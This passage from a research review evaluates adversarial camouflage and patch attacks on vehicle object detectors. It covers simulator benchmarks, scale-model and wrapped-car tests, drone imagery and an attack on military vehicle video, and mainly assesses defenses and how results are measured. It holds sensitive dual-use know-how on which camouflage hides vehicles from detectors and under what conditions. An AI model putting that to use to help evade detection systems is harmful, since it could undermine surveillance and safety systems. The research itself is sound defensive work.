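*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that robustness learned at one attack strength generalizes poorly even to other strengths. Training on weak attacks fails against strong ones, and training on strong attacks lowers accuracy on clean images and under weak attacks. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), which proposes cleaning images before classification, describes adversarial training as effective only against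 the attacks used in training. The averages of Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues and the clothing results for noise training suggest that this claim is too strong.

### Why noise training helps at all

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal derived a bound that offers a possible explanation. They split a network $f$ into a part $h$ that turns the image into features and a final part that turns the features into an answer. $L_S$ is the average worst-case loss over the training alterations $S$, and $L_T$ is the same for the attacker's larger set $T$. Then

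$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\big\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\big\|_2\Big].$$

The expectation measures how far the attacker can move an image's features on average. The constants $\sigma$ and $\rho$ limit how strongly the final part and the loss respond to this movement. A camouflage that barely moves the features can therefore do little extra damage, even though the detector never trained on it.

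Noise training penalizes features that change a lot when pixels anywhere in the image change slightly. If it also makes those features change less when pixels change a lot, that would explain why it protects against textures. Training with square patches applies this penalty in only one small area of the image at a time.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proved that if one kind of noise moves a model's features only slightly, there is a limit to how far another kind can move them. The proof requires the features to be a linear function of the image, along with some other conditions. They say it is unclear whether the result holds for neural networks and warn that the bound can be loose. Nobody has extended the result to painted vehicles.

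Zhang, Chang and colleagues provide some experimental support. They computed patches whose colours stayed within a narrow band, 17% of the full range, to get past a filter that blurs high-contrast patterns. With the filter applied, an ordinary Faster R-CNN scored an AP50 of 58.8%, while a noise-trained one scored 92.7%. They also found that patterns computed against a noise-trained detector had much higher contrast than normal parts of an image, at every scale of detail they measured.

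Noise training thus seems to make low-contrast patterns nearly harmless, so the attacker must use stronger ones. That would help explain why it protected Faster R-CNN much better against AdvCaT's limited colours than against the unrestricted clothing texture.

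## Simulator tests across viewpoint, lighting and distance

A driving simulator lets researchers photograph the same car from the same position under the same sun and change only its paint, so if a detector finds the plain car but misses the painted one, the paint must be the cause. This control is nearly impossible outdoors, because the light shifts between shots and nobody can put a camera back in exactly the same place. CARLA, one such simulator, provides towns, more than 40 vehicle models, and adjustable weather, sunlight and camera positions. It also records where every car is, so researchers don't have to draw the correct bounding boxes by hand.

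A simulator can't show how printing and dirt change a pattern's appearance, or how a real camera alters its colours. Simulated light and surfaces are also approximations, and two renderers can give very different results for the same texture. The next section covers how much of the effect remains on real objects.

### Vehicle results for 48 detectors

PADetBench (Lian and colleagues; journal version 2025) tested 23 published attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs. For each vehicle or person attack, the team rendered 7,200 images, one for each combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three locations. They ran 48 detectors on 24 such sets of images, once with all factors varying and six more times with only one varying. A small extra test on traffic signs brought the total to 8,256 evaluations.

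The vehicle tests covered eight computed textures and one random texture as a control. The table gives results for the random texture and for ACTIVE, which generally hurt detection the most. Recall is the share of cars present that the detector found.

| Detector | Recall, plain | Recall, random | Recall, ACTIVE | AP50, plain | AP50, random | AP50, ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 97.5% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 88.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
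| YOLOv8 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 90.3% | 92.9% | 79.1% | 76.1% |
| EfficientNet | 97.7% | 97.4% | 91.2% | 88.1% | 71.1% | 50.6% |
| VarifocalNet | 97.7% | 80.2% | 48.6% | 87.4% | 47.2% | 20.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6% | 47.9% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 37.5% | 14.1% |
| DETR | 74.6% | 32.8% | 23.2% | 63.6% | 11.4% | 4.8% |
| DAB-DETR | 98.0% | 90.9% | 92.8% | 83.8% | 39.1% | 19.4% |
| DDQ | 98.3% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 80.9% | 55.0% | 45.7% |

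The first four detectors are one-stage models, which predict boxes directly. Faster R-CNN is a two-stage model, which proposes regions and then classifies them. The last three use transformers. No family was reliably robust. The YOLO models did well, but VarifocalNet, also a one-stage detector, lost half its recall to ACTIVE. Among the transformers, DETR did very badly, while DDQ lost almost no recall.

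Most of the computed textures reduced detection less than random noise did. Against Faster R-CNN, only ACTIVE, CAMOU and POOPatch lowered recall below the 48% measured with the random texture. The other five left it between 49% and 75%. The comparison is a little unfair to the attacks, because some were designed for other targets. The weakest, 3D²Fool, was designed to mislead systems that estimate distance.

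All 48 detectors are standard models trained on COCO without adversarial training, so their differences come from their architecture and ordinary training. The textures were fixed patterns from earlier papers, so these were transfer attacks for most or all of the detectors. YOLOv5's high recall doesn't show that it would withstand camouflage computed against it.

### The case for reporting recall

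Lian and colleagues argue that recall is the most direct measure of a physical attack. The attacker wants the detector to miss the vehicle, and one minus recall is the share of vehicles missed. AP50 also counts false alarms elsewhere in the scene, which do not hide the vehicle.

The argument is good, but the recall figures seem to count boxes that an operator would never see. With the ACTIVE texture, DAB-DETR had a recall of 92.8% but an AP50 of only 19.4%. The most likely explanation is that it still drew a box on nearly every car but with very low confidence, so many wrong boxes ranked higher. A detector with a normal confidence cutoff would discard most of the boxes on cars. DDQ's apparent robustness is doubtful for the same reason, since its AP50 fell by 35 points while its recall barely changed.

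Lian and colleagues worry about attacks that lower a detector's confidence without removing the box, so they also average recall over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This doesn't solve the problem, because these are not confidence thresholds. Recall at a stated confidence cutoff would be more useful to an operator, especially if researchers chose the cutoff on images of unpainted cars and kept it fixed.

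### Varying one condition at a time

The single-factor tests give some idea of which conditions matter. The table shows recall for Faster R-CNN, one of the more easily fooled detectors.

| What varied | Plain | Random | CAMOU | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 84.6% | 47.9% | 33.7% | 26.8% |
| Weather | 98.8% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 56.2% |
| Location | 99.0% | 86.5% | 83.3% | 74.0% |
| Distance | 97.9% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 76.0% |
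| Direction around the car | 100% | 86.0% | 83.0% | 77.0% |

ACTIVE lowered recall by 43 points when the weather varied, and by 22 to 25 points when the location, distance or direction did. When everything varied, the drop was 58 points. Difficult conditions may reinforce one another, for example when the car is both far away and in fog. The settings held fixed in the single-factor tests may also have been easy ones. YOLOv5 found nearly every car in all these tests, whatever the texture, so the effects of weather and distance depend strongly on the detector.

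Conditions that make detection harder can also weaken an attack. Lian and colleagues report that several attacks on YOLOv7 became more effective after they removed bad weather, night scenes and distant cameras. They use this to explain why published attacks did worse in their benchmark, PADetBench, than in the original papers. With the ACTIVE texture, YOLOv7's AP50 was 76% in PADetBench, compared with 42% in the tests by Suryanto and colleagues. At a long distance or in fog, the camera may no longer resolve the pattern even though the car's outline is still visible.

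Suryanto and colleagues separated the effects of camera distance, direction and pitch in their own comparison of attacks. Pitch affected the results more than distance or direction did, and ACTIVE was fairly stable over distance. The effect of pitch matters for drones, which may see a vehicle from almost any height.

### Which factors decide whether an attack works

Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *ALLUDE*, computed new textures under many conditions. Their system calculates a texture with a differentiable renderer and applies it to the object in Unreal Engine, the game engine CARLA is built on. They could combine ten objects, each in its own scene, with five camera paths, nine kinds of weather, four attack algorithms and three detectors, for a total of 5,400 configurations.

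The researchers ran 100 simulated attacks, chosen so that each object, path, kind of weather, algorithm and detector appeared about equally often. They excluded 14 because the detector couldn't find the object even without an attack. They counted an attack as successful if it brought AP50 below 50%, and 40 of the remaining 86 (46.5%) succeeded. In 62 cases, AP50 fell by at least ten points.

They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the chance of success from the five factors, and measured how much worse the model fitted when they removed each factor.

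| Factor removed | Loss of fit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 22% | 0.002 |
| Camera path | 10% | 0.020 |
| Weather | 4% | 0.84 |
| Attack algorithm | 2% | 0.51 |
| Detector | Under 1% | 0.75 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Only the object and the camera path had p-values below the usual limit of 0.05. But 86 attacks are few for a model that estimates 26 effects, so the other three factors could still matter. For example, success rates ranged from 38% against YOLOv11 to 56% against Faster R-CNN, and a larger test might confirm that difference.

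The attacks hid traffic lights in all eight cases, buses in eight of ten and cars in four of eight. They succeeded against only one of ten pedestrians and no fire hydrants. Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognize people and hydrants mainly by their outline, which paint can't change. However, the texture could cover the whole car but only the pedestrian's clothing, and Unreal Engine applied textures differently to different objects.

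PADetBench similarly found that attacks lowered average recall by up to half for vehicles but by less than a fifth for people. Lian and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the use of flat patches in most of the attacks on people. If people really are harder to hide than vehicles, a defense that works against patterned clothing may work less well against vehicle camouflage.

The success rate also varied widely between camera paths:

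| Camera path | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Fixed, raised and looking down | 78% |
| Full circle at about 5 to 10 m | 65% |
| Full circle at about 20 to 30 m | 45% |
| Fixed, in front of the object | 41% |
| Flyover at about 6 to 30 m | 20% |

The flyover was hardest for the attacker because it combined changing angles with changing distances. The raised fixed camera was the easiest to attack, but the frontal fixed camera was harder than either circular path, so the results only partly support Phute and colleagues' conclusion that fixed views are the easiest. Each path accounts for about a fifth of the 86 attacks, so the exact order is uncertain.

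Their claim that benchmarks with static viewpoints can't reveal the effect of camera movement seems too strong. The detectors in both benchmarks judge one image at a time, so only the range of views matters, and PADetBench's camera settings combine into 80 positions. Testing from many fixed positions would therefore reveal a problem that testing from one or two would miss.

### Published textures on one car

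Phute and colleagues computed each of the 86 attacks for the same weather in which they tested it. Their weather result therefore applies to an attacker who can change the pattern to suit the weather, whereas a painted vehicle has to keep the same pattern in all weather.

A second experiment comes closer to that situation. The researchers put five fixed textures on an Audi E-Tron and tested them with DETR. Three of the textures, CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA, came from earlier work that targeted other detectors. The researchers computed the fourth, ALLUDE, against DETR itself, but only for a raised fixed camera at clear noon. The fifth was random noise. The table gives AP50, and the weather tests all used the raised fixed camera.

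| Condition | Plain | Random | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | ALLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Dusk | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Night | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Light rain | 100% | 53% | 43% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium rain | 100% | 10% | 2% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Heavy rain | 100% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Light fog | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
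| Medium fog | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Heavy fog | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noon, fixed in front | 100% | 96% | 100% | 53% | 20% | 33% |
| Noon, flyover | 89% | 64% | 76% | 82% | 55% | 78% |
| Noon, near circle | 94% | 70% | 70% | 76% | 59% | 76% |
| Noon, far circle | 100% | 95% | 97% | 86% | 49% | 95% |

RAUCA and ALLUDE hid the car completely in all nine kinds of weather. ALLUDE's result is less impressive because the camera stayed where it had been during optimisation. When the camera circled at a distance, ALLUDE's AP50 was 95%. RAUCA did better with a moving camera, as one might expect from a texture computed over many views and kinds of weather, but its AP50 still rose to between 49% and 59%.

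An AP50 of about 50% over a whole flight is a poor result for someone trying to hide a vehicle, because the detector probably finds the car in many frames and an operator may need only a few. But an attacker who knows where the camera will be, for example because it is fixed above a gate, could do much better than these averages suggest.

No texture in this test was computed against DETR over many views, so the figures for moving cameras don't show the best an attacker could do. The 86 attacks are a better guide to this because the researchers computed them for the camera path used in each test, but only 20% succeeded in the flyover.

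### The random-texture control

The random texture in the table was not optimised against any detector, yet it hid the car completely at night and almost completely in heavy rain. DETR detected the plain car perfectly in both conditions, so darkness and rain alone don't explain the misses. This suggests that part of the effect of adversarial camouflage comes from unusual paint, though Phute and colleagues don't draw that inference themselves.

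How much optimisation adds depends on the conditions. At night, every texture brought AP50 to zero, so it is impossible to tell whether optimisation added anything. At clear noon, from the raised camera, the random texture had no effect but RAUCA still hid the car, so RAUCA's effect came entirely from its particular pattern. Similarly, in light fog, AP50 was 6% with FCA and 100% with the random texture.

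With a moving camera, most of the computed patterns were no better than random noise at hiding the car. Averaged over the flyover and the two circles, AP50 was 94% for the plain car, 76% for the random texture, and between 81% and 83% for CAMOU, FCA and ALLUDE. Only RAUCA, at 54%, did better than the random texture. A comparison with the plain car alone would make all of these textures look modestly successful.

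This may be partly peculiar to DETR. In PADetBench, a random texture lowered DETR's AP50 from 64% to 11%, but YOLOv5's only from 89% to 76%. Suryanto and colleagues found a similar difference with their own random texture, which lowered AP50 from 84% to 48% for Deformable DETR, a related model, but only from 93% to 86% for YOLOv7. ACTIVE lowered AP50 to 15% and 42% respectively, so optimisation clearly added a lot against both models in that test.

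In their tests on YOLOv3, AP50 was 91% for the plain car, 77% for FCA and 70% for the random texture. Because the random-texture control lowered AP50 more than FCA did, there's no sign that FCA's optimisation helped at all in that simulator. A comparison with the plain car alone would have suggested that FCA worked to some degree.

A single random texture is an incomplete control because it differs from factory paint in colour, brightness and fineness of detail, any of which might matter at night. Testing a car in plain paint of the same average colour would show whether the noise disrupts detection or the car is just harder to see. Testing several random textures would show how much the result depends on the sample. It could depend heavily, given that random noise succeeded in heavy fog and CAMOU failed.

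### How the renderer can decide the result

The renderer is a major reason FCA performs poorly in these tests. Suryanto and colleagues measured YOLOv3's AP50 on four camouflages, including their own, first in the renderer used to compute each camouflage and then with the painted car rendered fully in Unreal Engine. They used the same town and car, an Audi E-Tron, throughout.

| Texture | Original renderer | Unreal Engine |
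|---|---|---|
| Plain car | – | 99.6% |
| DAS (partial coverage) | 88.6% | 96.1% |
| FCA | 52.1% | 92.3% |
| DTA | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| ACTIVE | 1.3% | 7.3% |

All four textures became weaker, but only FCA went from a strong effect to almost none. The researchers attribute FCA's drop to the reflections described earlier. DTA was made with a renderer that did model light and reflections but placed the pattern less accurately on the curved body.

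These researchers were promoting ACTIVE, so they had an interest in finding fault with FCA. The independent test by Phute and colleagues partly supports them. At clear noon, with the camera raised, FCA had no effect on DETR either. It worked at dusk and in fog, where reflections are presumably weaker. But CAMOU and the random texture also became effective at dusk, so reflections may not fully explain the results.

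Pasting a pattern onto finished images can distort results even more. Some researchers render the object with a plain coloured placeholder, find its corners in each image and paste the pattern over it. Phute and colleagues note that an error of a few pixels can make the pattern look quite different from one frame to the next, while a real pattern would stay the same. The pasted pattern also doesn't respond properly to the light in the scene. They argue that this makes attacks look stronger and defenses less robust than they are.

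The way a texture is wrapped around the car also matters. The E-Tron model in CARLA mirrors one side of its texture onto the other, while the published textures have different patterns on the left and right. Phute and colleagues therefore had to give the car a new UV map to apply those textures correctly. The original map would have scrambled the patterns, and the attacks might have failed for a reason unrelated to the detector.

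With so many possible differences, rankings from one simulator don't carry over reliably to another. In PADetBench, which also tested FCA, CAMOU degraded Faster R-CNN's detection more than any other texture except ACTIVE. In the E-Tron tests, CAMOU was the weakest of the published textures.

### Testing a defended detector in a simulator

These results suggest testing a patch-trained vehicle detector from many camera heights, directions and distances, in several kinds of weather, and with a renderer that models reflections. With fixed views, a sound defense could look useless if the attacker computed the camouflage for the test camera. An ordinary detector could also look well defended if the camouflage was an older texture that fails in that renderer.

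The random texture is just as important for a defense as for an attack. Suppose an ordinary and a defended detector find the following shares of cars at the same confidence cutoff (the figures are invented):

| Detector | Plain | Random texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| Defended | 93% | 90% | 50% |

The defended detector's detection rate is 20 points higher than the undefended detector's for both camouflaged and randomly painted cars. For both detectors, camouflage lowers the detection rate by 40 points more than random paint does. The training may therefore have improved detection of cars with unusual paint without making the detector more resistant to optimised patterns. That would still help in practice, but a defender could probably get the same benefit more easily by training on cars with random textures.

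Zhang, Hu and colleagues included this control in their clothing tests of defended detectors, but neither vehicle benchmark provides the same comparison for a defense, because all three detectors in ALLUDE and all 48 in PADetBench are ordinary pretrained models. Researchers could add a patch-trained detector to either benchmark, since both are open source and accept new models. ALLUDE can compute a new camouflage against the added detector. In PADetBench, researchers would have to supply one themselves, because the published textures would test only whether camouflage made for other detectors transfers to the new one.

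## Tests on model cars, a real car and military vehicles

Physical tests show whether a camouflage still works after being printed, stuck onto a curved body and photographed with a real camera. Researchers usually run these tests on model cars, where computed camouflage often works well. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, wrapped a full-size car and found a much smaller effect. Neither they nor the researchers who used model cars tested a printed camouflage on a detector trained against patches. Their results therefore show how well the camouflage works against ordinary detectors, and only indirectly what a defense would have to withstand.

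### Scale models

Wrapping a real car is expensive and slow, so most camouflage researchers use models. R-PGA used a 1:24 toy car, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used printed Audi models at the same scale, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* used a projector and 3D-printed models. A 1:20 model 2 m from the camera appears the same size as a real car 40 m away, so researchers can test long viewing distances in a small room. The surroundings, the light and the surface of the model are harder to scale.

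Liu, Wang and colleagues computed a camouflage to fool four detectors at once, printed it on matte film and stuck it to a factory-made 1:18 scale model. They photographed the model from various angles and distances and counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence fell below 50%.

| Detectors | Success in CARLA | Success on the 1:18 model |
|---|---|---|
| The four used to compute the camouflage | 76.8% | 65.7% |
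| Convolutional detectors | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Transformer-based detectors | 80.0% | 70.6% |

The camouflage's success rate was only 9 to 11 points lower on the model car than in the simulator. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. But they don't report how often the unpainted model car also scored below 50%, which makes the success rates hard to interpret.

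That figure can be large. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested a 3D-printed 1:20 Chevrolet Impala in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*. At the same 50% cutoff, ordinary detectors missed the unpainted model in 16% to 42% of frames. The team filmed the model with a phone, from level height and from 20° above, on a turntable that took about 28 seconds to rotate. Their attack, PAV-Camou, covers much but not all of the bodywork. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector found the car.

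| Detector | Unpainted | Random texture | FCA | PAV-Camou | PAV-Camou, simpler renderer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 81.8% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 62.5% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 1.1% | 78.4% |
| SSD | 84.1% | 95.5% | 87.5% | 70.5% | 77.3% |
| DETR | 80.7% | 69.3% | 54.5% | 20.5% | 39.8% |
| DINO | 58.0% | 45.5% | 5.7% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| DDQ | 78.4% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 14.8% | 28.4% |

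Every percentage here is a multiple of 1/88, so each texture was probably tested on 88 sampled frames, with YOLOv3 detecting the PAV-Camou car in only one. The camouflage was computed against Faster R-CNN, and it transferred well to four of the other five detectors but badly to SSD. Liu, Yan and colleagues call PAV-Camou the strongest attack overall, but FCA did better against DINO. FCA may also have been at a disadvantage, because they reproduced it by cutting the pattern out of rendered images.

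The last column shows that the camouflage's effectiveness depends heavily on the renderer. PAV-Camou normally draws the painted parts of the car with a differentiable renderer and everything else with a more realistic one. When the researchers used the differentiable renderer for the whole image, Faster R-CNN detected the car with the resulting texture in half of the frames, and YOLOv3 detected it more often than the unpainted car. Leaving out a step that reduces stretching of the printed pattern weakened the camouflage by a similar amount.

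Liu, Yan and colleagues also tested PAV-Camou on an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, though only in simulation. The attack success rate was 75.6%, compared with 89.8% against the ordinary detector. Adversarial training was the best of the five defenses they tried, followed by FNC, which limits strong signals inside the network, at 81.4%. This is one of the few published results for a camouflaged vehicle and an adversarially trained detector, but it provides little evidence about patch-based training because the paper's only reference for the training method is to early work on faint noise across the whole image. The researchers also don't report whether they recomputed the camouflage against the trained detector. If they reused the old camouflage, an attack adapted to that detector would presumably have succeeded more often.

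### A full-size Peugeot

Di and colleagues wrapped a Peugeot 307 sedan in matte vinyl film, chosen because it reflects little sunlight. They turned the car to face each of the four compass directions and photographed it from all around at two distances, and from a rooftop about two storeys up. They took 394 photographs, some before the wrapping and some after, and ran six ordinary COCO-trained detectors on them with a confidence cutoff of 0.25.

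| Detector | AP50, plain | AP50, wrapped | Miss rate, plain | Miss rate, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.8% | 94.1% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 98.7% | 95.9% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| YOLO11 | 99.0% | 97.2% | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| SSD | 99.5% | 98.5% | 14.1% | 12.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.4% | 92.0% | 13.6% | 10.4% |
| RT-DETR | 99.5% | 98.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

AP50 fell by only 1 to 5.4 points, but the miss rates are more informative for an operator. At the confidence cutoff, YOLOv5 went from missing about one car in 26 to missing one in six. A detector that finds 83% of the cars can't reach an AP50 of 94%, so the AP50 figures must include boxes below the cutoff, which an operator would never see.

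SSD and Faster R-CNN missed fewer cars after the wrapping. Camouflage is unlikely to have helped them, so something else probably changed between the two sets of photographs, such as the light or the exact camera positions. Faster R-CNN's miss rate fell by 3.2 points, which is more than the rates for YOLO11 and RT-DETR rose. Only the changes for YOLOv5 and perhaps YOLOv8 are clearly larger than this kind of variation.

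Failed attacks often still lowered the detector's confidence, in one example from 0.90 to 0.74. When an attack succeeded, the detector either drew no box or labeled the car as something else, such as a vase, a skateboard or a suitcase. Di and colleagues suggest that the bare windows, wheels and headlights helped the detectors, and sometimes led them to name another kind of vehicle.

These results were compared with tests of the same camouflage in simulation and on a scale model. The table gives miss rates before and after the camouflage was applied.

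| Setting | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 28.8% → 59.5% | 29.2% → 63.2% | 13.1% → 63.3% |
| Scale model | 31.6% → 19.8% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% |
| Real car | 3.9% → 17.0% | 4.7% → 10.5% | 0.0% → 2.5% |

The baselines differ too much for the rise in percentage points to be a good basis for comparison. Relative to detections without camouflage, the wrap reduced YOLOv5's detections by 43% in simulation and 14% on the real car. It reduced RT-DETR's by 58% in simulation, 45% on the scale model and 2.5% on the real car. Testing RT-DETR only on a scale model would therefore have badly overstated the danger from this particular wrap.

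The scale-model results don't fall between the other two for every detector, although Di and colleagues describe them that way. YOLOv5 missed fewer of the model cars with camouflage than without it, but it also drew many more wrong boxes, and its precision fell from 97% to 45%.

All three detectors were also far worse at detecting the unpainted car in simulation and at small scale than at detecting the real Peugeot. They were trained on photographs of real cars, so toy and rendered cars differ a little from their training data. I expect weaker camouflage could push these borderline detections below the cutoff, although nobody has tested that explanation.

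### Evening and drone photographs

Di and colleagues took another 200 photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed the car in 7.6% of these, Faster R-CNN in 0.5% and SSD in none. The researchers conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage because the camera no longer captures the fine details of the pattern.

That is plausible, but the researchers took no evening photographs of the unwrapped car. Faster R-CNN and SSD missed the unwrapped car in about 14% of daytime photographs, and did better than that on the camouflaged car in the evening. Something other than weaker camouflage evidently made the evening photographs easier. In the simulator tests by Phute and colleagues, dusk had the opposite effect, and textures that had no effect on DETR at noon hid the car completely at dusk.

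The drone photographs are the most relevant to military use but the weakest evidence. In examples that Di and colleagues report from 26 overhead pictures, YOLOv5 labelled the car a snowboard, Faster R-CNN a bottle, and both YOLOv9 and DETR a cell phone. Di and colleagues give no miss rates and, again, no pictures of the unwrapped car for comparison. They conclude that cars in this camouflage are especially easy to misidentify from above, because the roof fills most of the view and the wheels are hidden.

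The camouflage may have had little to do with the cell phone label. Liu, Yan and colleagues found that a detector also gave that label to a rendered car without camouflage when the car was viewed from above. The detector's accuracy dropped quickly once the camera was more than 45° above the horizontal, so they left such views out of their experiments. Common training sets contain few pictures of cars from above. The 26 photographs can't show whether a detector trained on aerial images would have recognized the wrapped Peugeot.

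### Why the wrapped car is a weak test of the attack

Several features of the Peugeot test probably made the camouflage less effective than it could have been. The texture was computed for a different vehicle in an earlier project, so Di and colleagues had to fit it to the Peugeot. They matched the hood, doors, roof and trunk of the two cars, rescaled the pattern separately for each part, and blended the seams. Each step changed the pattern the optimiser had found.

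They also had to enlarge a pattern sized for a 1:24 model to cover a full-size car. They used a neural network that adds plausible fine detail to a blurry image. The network uses no information about the attack, so the detail it adds may not be the kind that fools a detector.

The effect of changing the vehicle is uncertain. Liu, Wang and colleagues took a camouflage computed for an SUV and applied it to a sports car and a minibus in the simulator, changing only the UV map. They report that it still worked well, but they show selected examples without success rates, and the camouflage had been computed against four very different detectors.

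The Peugeot's texture had been computed against YOLOv3 alone, so the test was a transfer attack on all six detectors. The camouflage worked best against YOLOv5, an early successor of YOLOv3, and less well against the newer YOLO models and the transformer RT-DETR, which is consistent with a transfer attack. The results don't show how well a camouflage computed for a Peugeot 307 against RT-DETR would work.

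Other gaps could have biased the result in either direction. About a week passed between the two sets of photographs while the film was made and fitted, and the weather and light changed. Di and colleagues also did not test a random pattern, which might have raised YOLOv5's miss rate almost as much. Wrapping a second car would have cost more, but a cheaper control, such as a plain film of a similar average colour, would have helped.

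Finally, all six detectors were undefended. Running a patch-trained detector on the same photographs would have been easy but would have shown little. RT-DETR missed only 2.5% of the wrapped cars without any defense, so if a patch-trained detector did as well, its training might not be the reason. To test a defense physically, researchers need a camouflage that hides the same car from an undefended detector, and preferably one computed against the defended detector too.

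### Whether digital tests are enough

Li and colleagues tested their defended detector PBCAT mainly on digital images and consider this sufficient. The usual reasoning is that printing and photographing a pattern only weakens it, so a detector that withstands the digital version should also withstand the printed one. The drop from 43% to 14% for YOLOv5 on the Peugeot seems to support this.

The argument can be made exact. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be all the images that the digital attacker can produce, and $\mathcal{P}$ all the photographs that a physical attacker can bring about by painting the car. If every photograph in $\mathcal{P}$ is also in $\mathcal{D}$, then

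$$\max_{z\in\mathcal{P}} L\big(f_\theta(z),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{z\in\mathcal{D}} L\big(f_\theta(z),y\big),$$

where $L$ is the detector's loss on an image $z$ with correct answer $y$. The worst physical attack can't be worse than the worst digital one.

This helps a defender only if the digital attacker has found something close to the worst case and the digital images include everything a real camera might see. The second condition is nearly met when the attacker can freely set the pixels of a real photograph, but it is not met when the images come from a renderer, because a renderer only approximates a painted car.

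A renderer's errors often make an attack look stronger than it is. FCA, for example, worked well in its own simple renderer but barely at all in a more realistic one. A defender who tests against such an attack is being too strict, which is harmless, but errors that hide a stronger attack are dangerous. Two versions of PAV-Camou differed only in the renderer used, and Faster R-CNN found the printed model in 50% of frames with the simpler renderer's version and 9% with the other. A defender who had optimised test patterns only with the simpler renderer might have certified a detector that the better camouflage defeats.

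Physical attacks are also not always weaker than simulated ones. In simulation, PAV-Camou had a success rate of 83% against YOLOv3. On the turntable, YOLOv3 missed the camouflaged car in 98% of the frames in which it had found the plain one. Against SSD, the success rate was 87% in simulation, but on the turntable SSD missed the camouflaged car in only 16% of the frames in which it had found the plain one. The turntable videos covered only two camera heights, so part of the difference may come from which views were filmed. Still, a defender could not have predicted either turntable result by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated success rate.

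Patch tests on real cars show the same unevenness. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 m on the car's roof with long strips laid on the ground around the car. They tested both against a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead images, using cameras 40 m up in a building and 60 m up on a drone. The table shows how much of the detector's objectness score (its confidence that a box contains an object) remained with each patch in place.

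| Patch | Digital test | Street, sun | Street, shade | Car park, sun | Car park, shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 27% | 25–29% | 20–26% | 51–75% | 21% |
| Around the car | 14% | 43–75% | – | – | – |

The strips around the car lowered the score more than the roof patch did in the digital test, but clearly less on a real street. The roof patch worked as well on the street as in the digital test, and slightly better in the shade. However, Woo and Lee averaged the digital and physical scores differently, so small differences between them mean little. In the sunny car park, the same kind of patch lost most of its effect. Their table of physical results cites an earlier work, so the measurements may not be new.

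The reversal also depends on the measure. The strips were stronger in the digital test by objectness score, but the roof patch was already slightly stronger there by mean average precision, leaving 6.0% compared with 7.5% for the strips.

Light and weather that the test didn't cover cause a similar problem. DETR's results in the simulator suggest that a detector could pass a digital test set at noon and fail outdoors at dusk, even with an accurate renderer.

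Digital tests are good evidence when the attacker computes the pattern against the defended detector, uses a renderer that has been checked against photographs, and covers the light, weather and camera positions in which the detector will work. PBCAT's tests meet the first condition. A defender who has only physical results has weaker evidence that the detector is robust, because a printed pattern can fail due to the printer, the glue or the sun, whereas a strong digital attack avoids these problems. But if a printed pattern does fool the detector, that is stronger evidence of a weakness than a digital failure, because the attack has worked under real conditions.

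### Military imagery

Published tests on military vehicles are scarce, and the most detailed one tests a different kind of attack. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), working at the Dutch research organisation TNO, attacked a YOLOv3 detector. They used a public video dataset of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, several other Soviet-designed armoured vehicles, a pickup truck and an SUV. Each vehicle drove in a circle at distances of 1 to 5 km from the cameras, which recorded visible light and mid-wave infrared, a band in which warm objects glow.

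The attack left the vehicles unaltered and added one faint pattern to the whole video image. No pixel changed by more than 8/255 of its range, which is twice the global noise used to train PBCAT. An opponent can't produce this pattern with paint and needs access to the camera or its data stream, as well as to the detector's weights.

A pattern computed only from infrared images taken by day at 1,500 m also worked at the seven other ranges tested. Mean average precision fell from 0.55 to 0.07. The abstract reports a median reduction of over 95%, but the paper's table of results by range gives a median of about 90%, with values from 78% to 100%. The 100% comes from the longest range, 4,500 m, where the detector scored only 0.10 before the attack, so the absolute drop was small. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

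A pattern computed from two of the vehicles transferred even better to the other seven, with a median reduction of 97%. In visible light, the average reduction was lower, at 75%.

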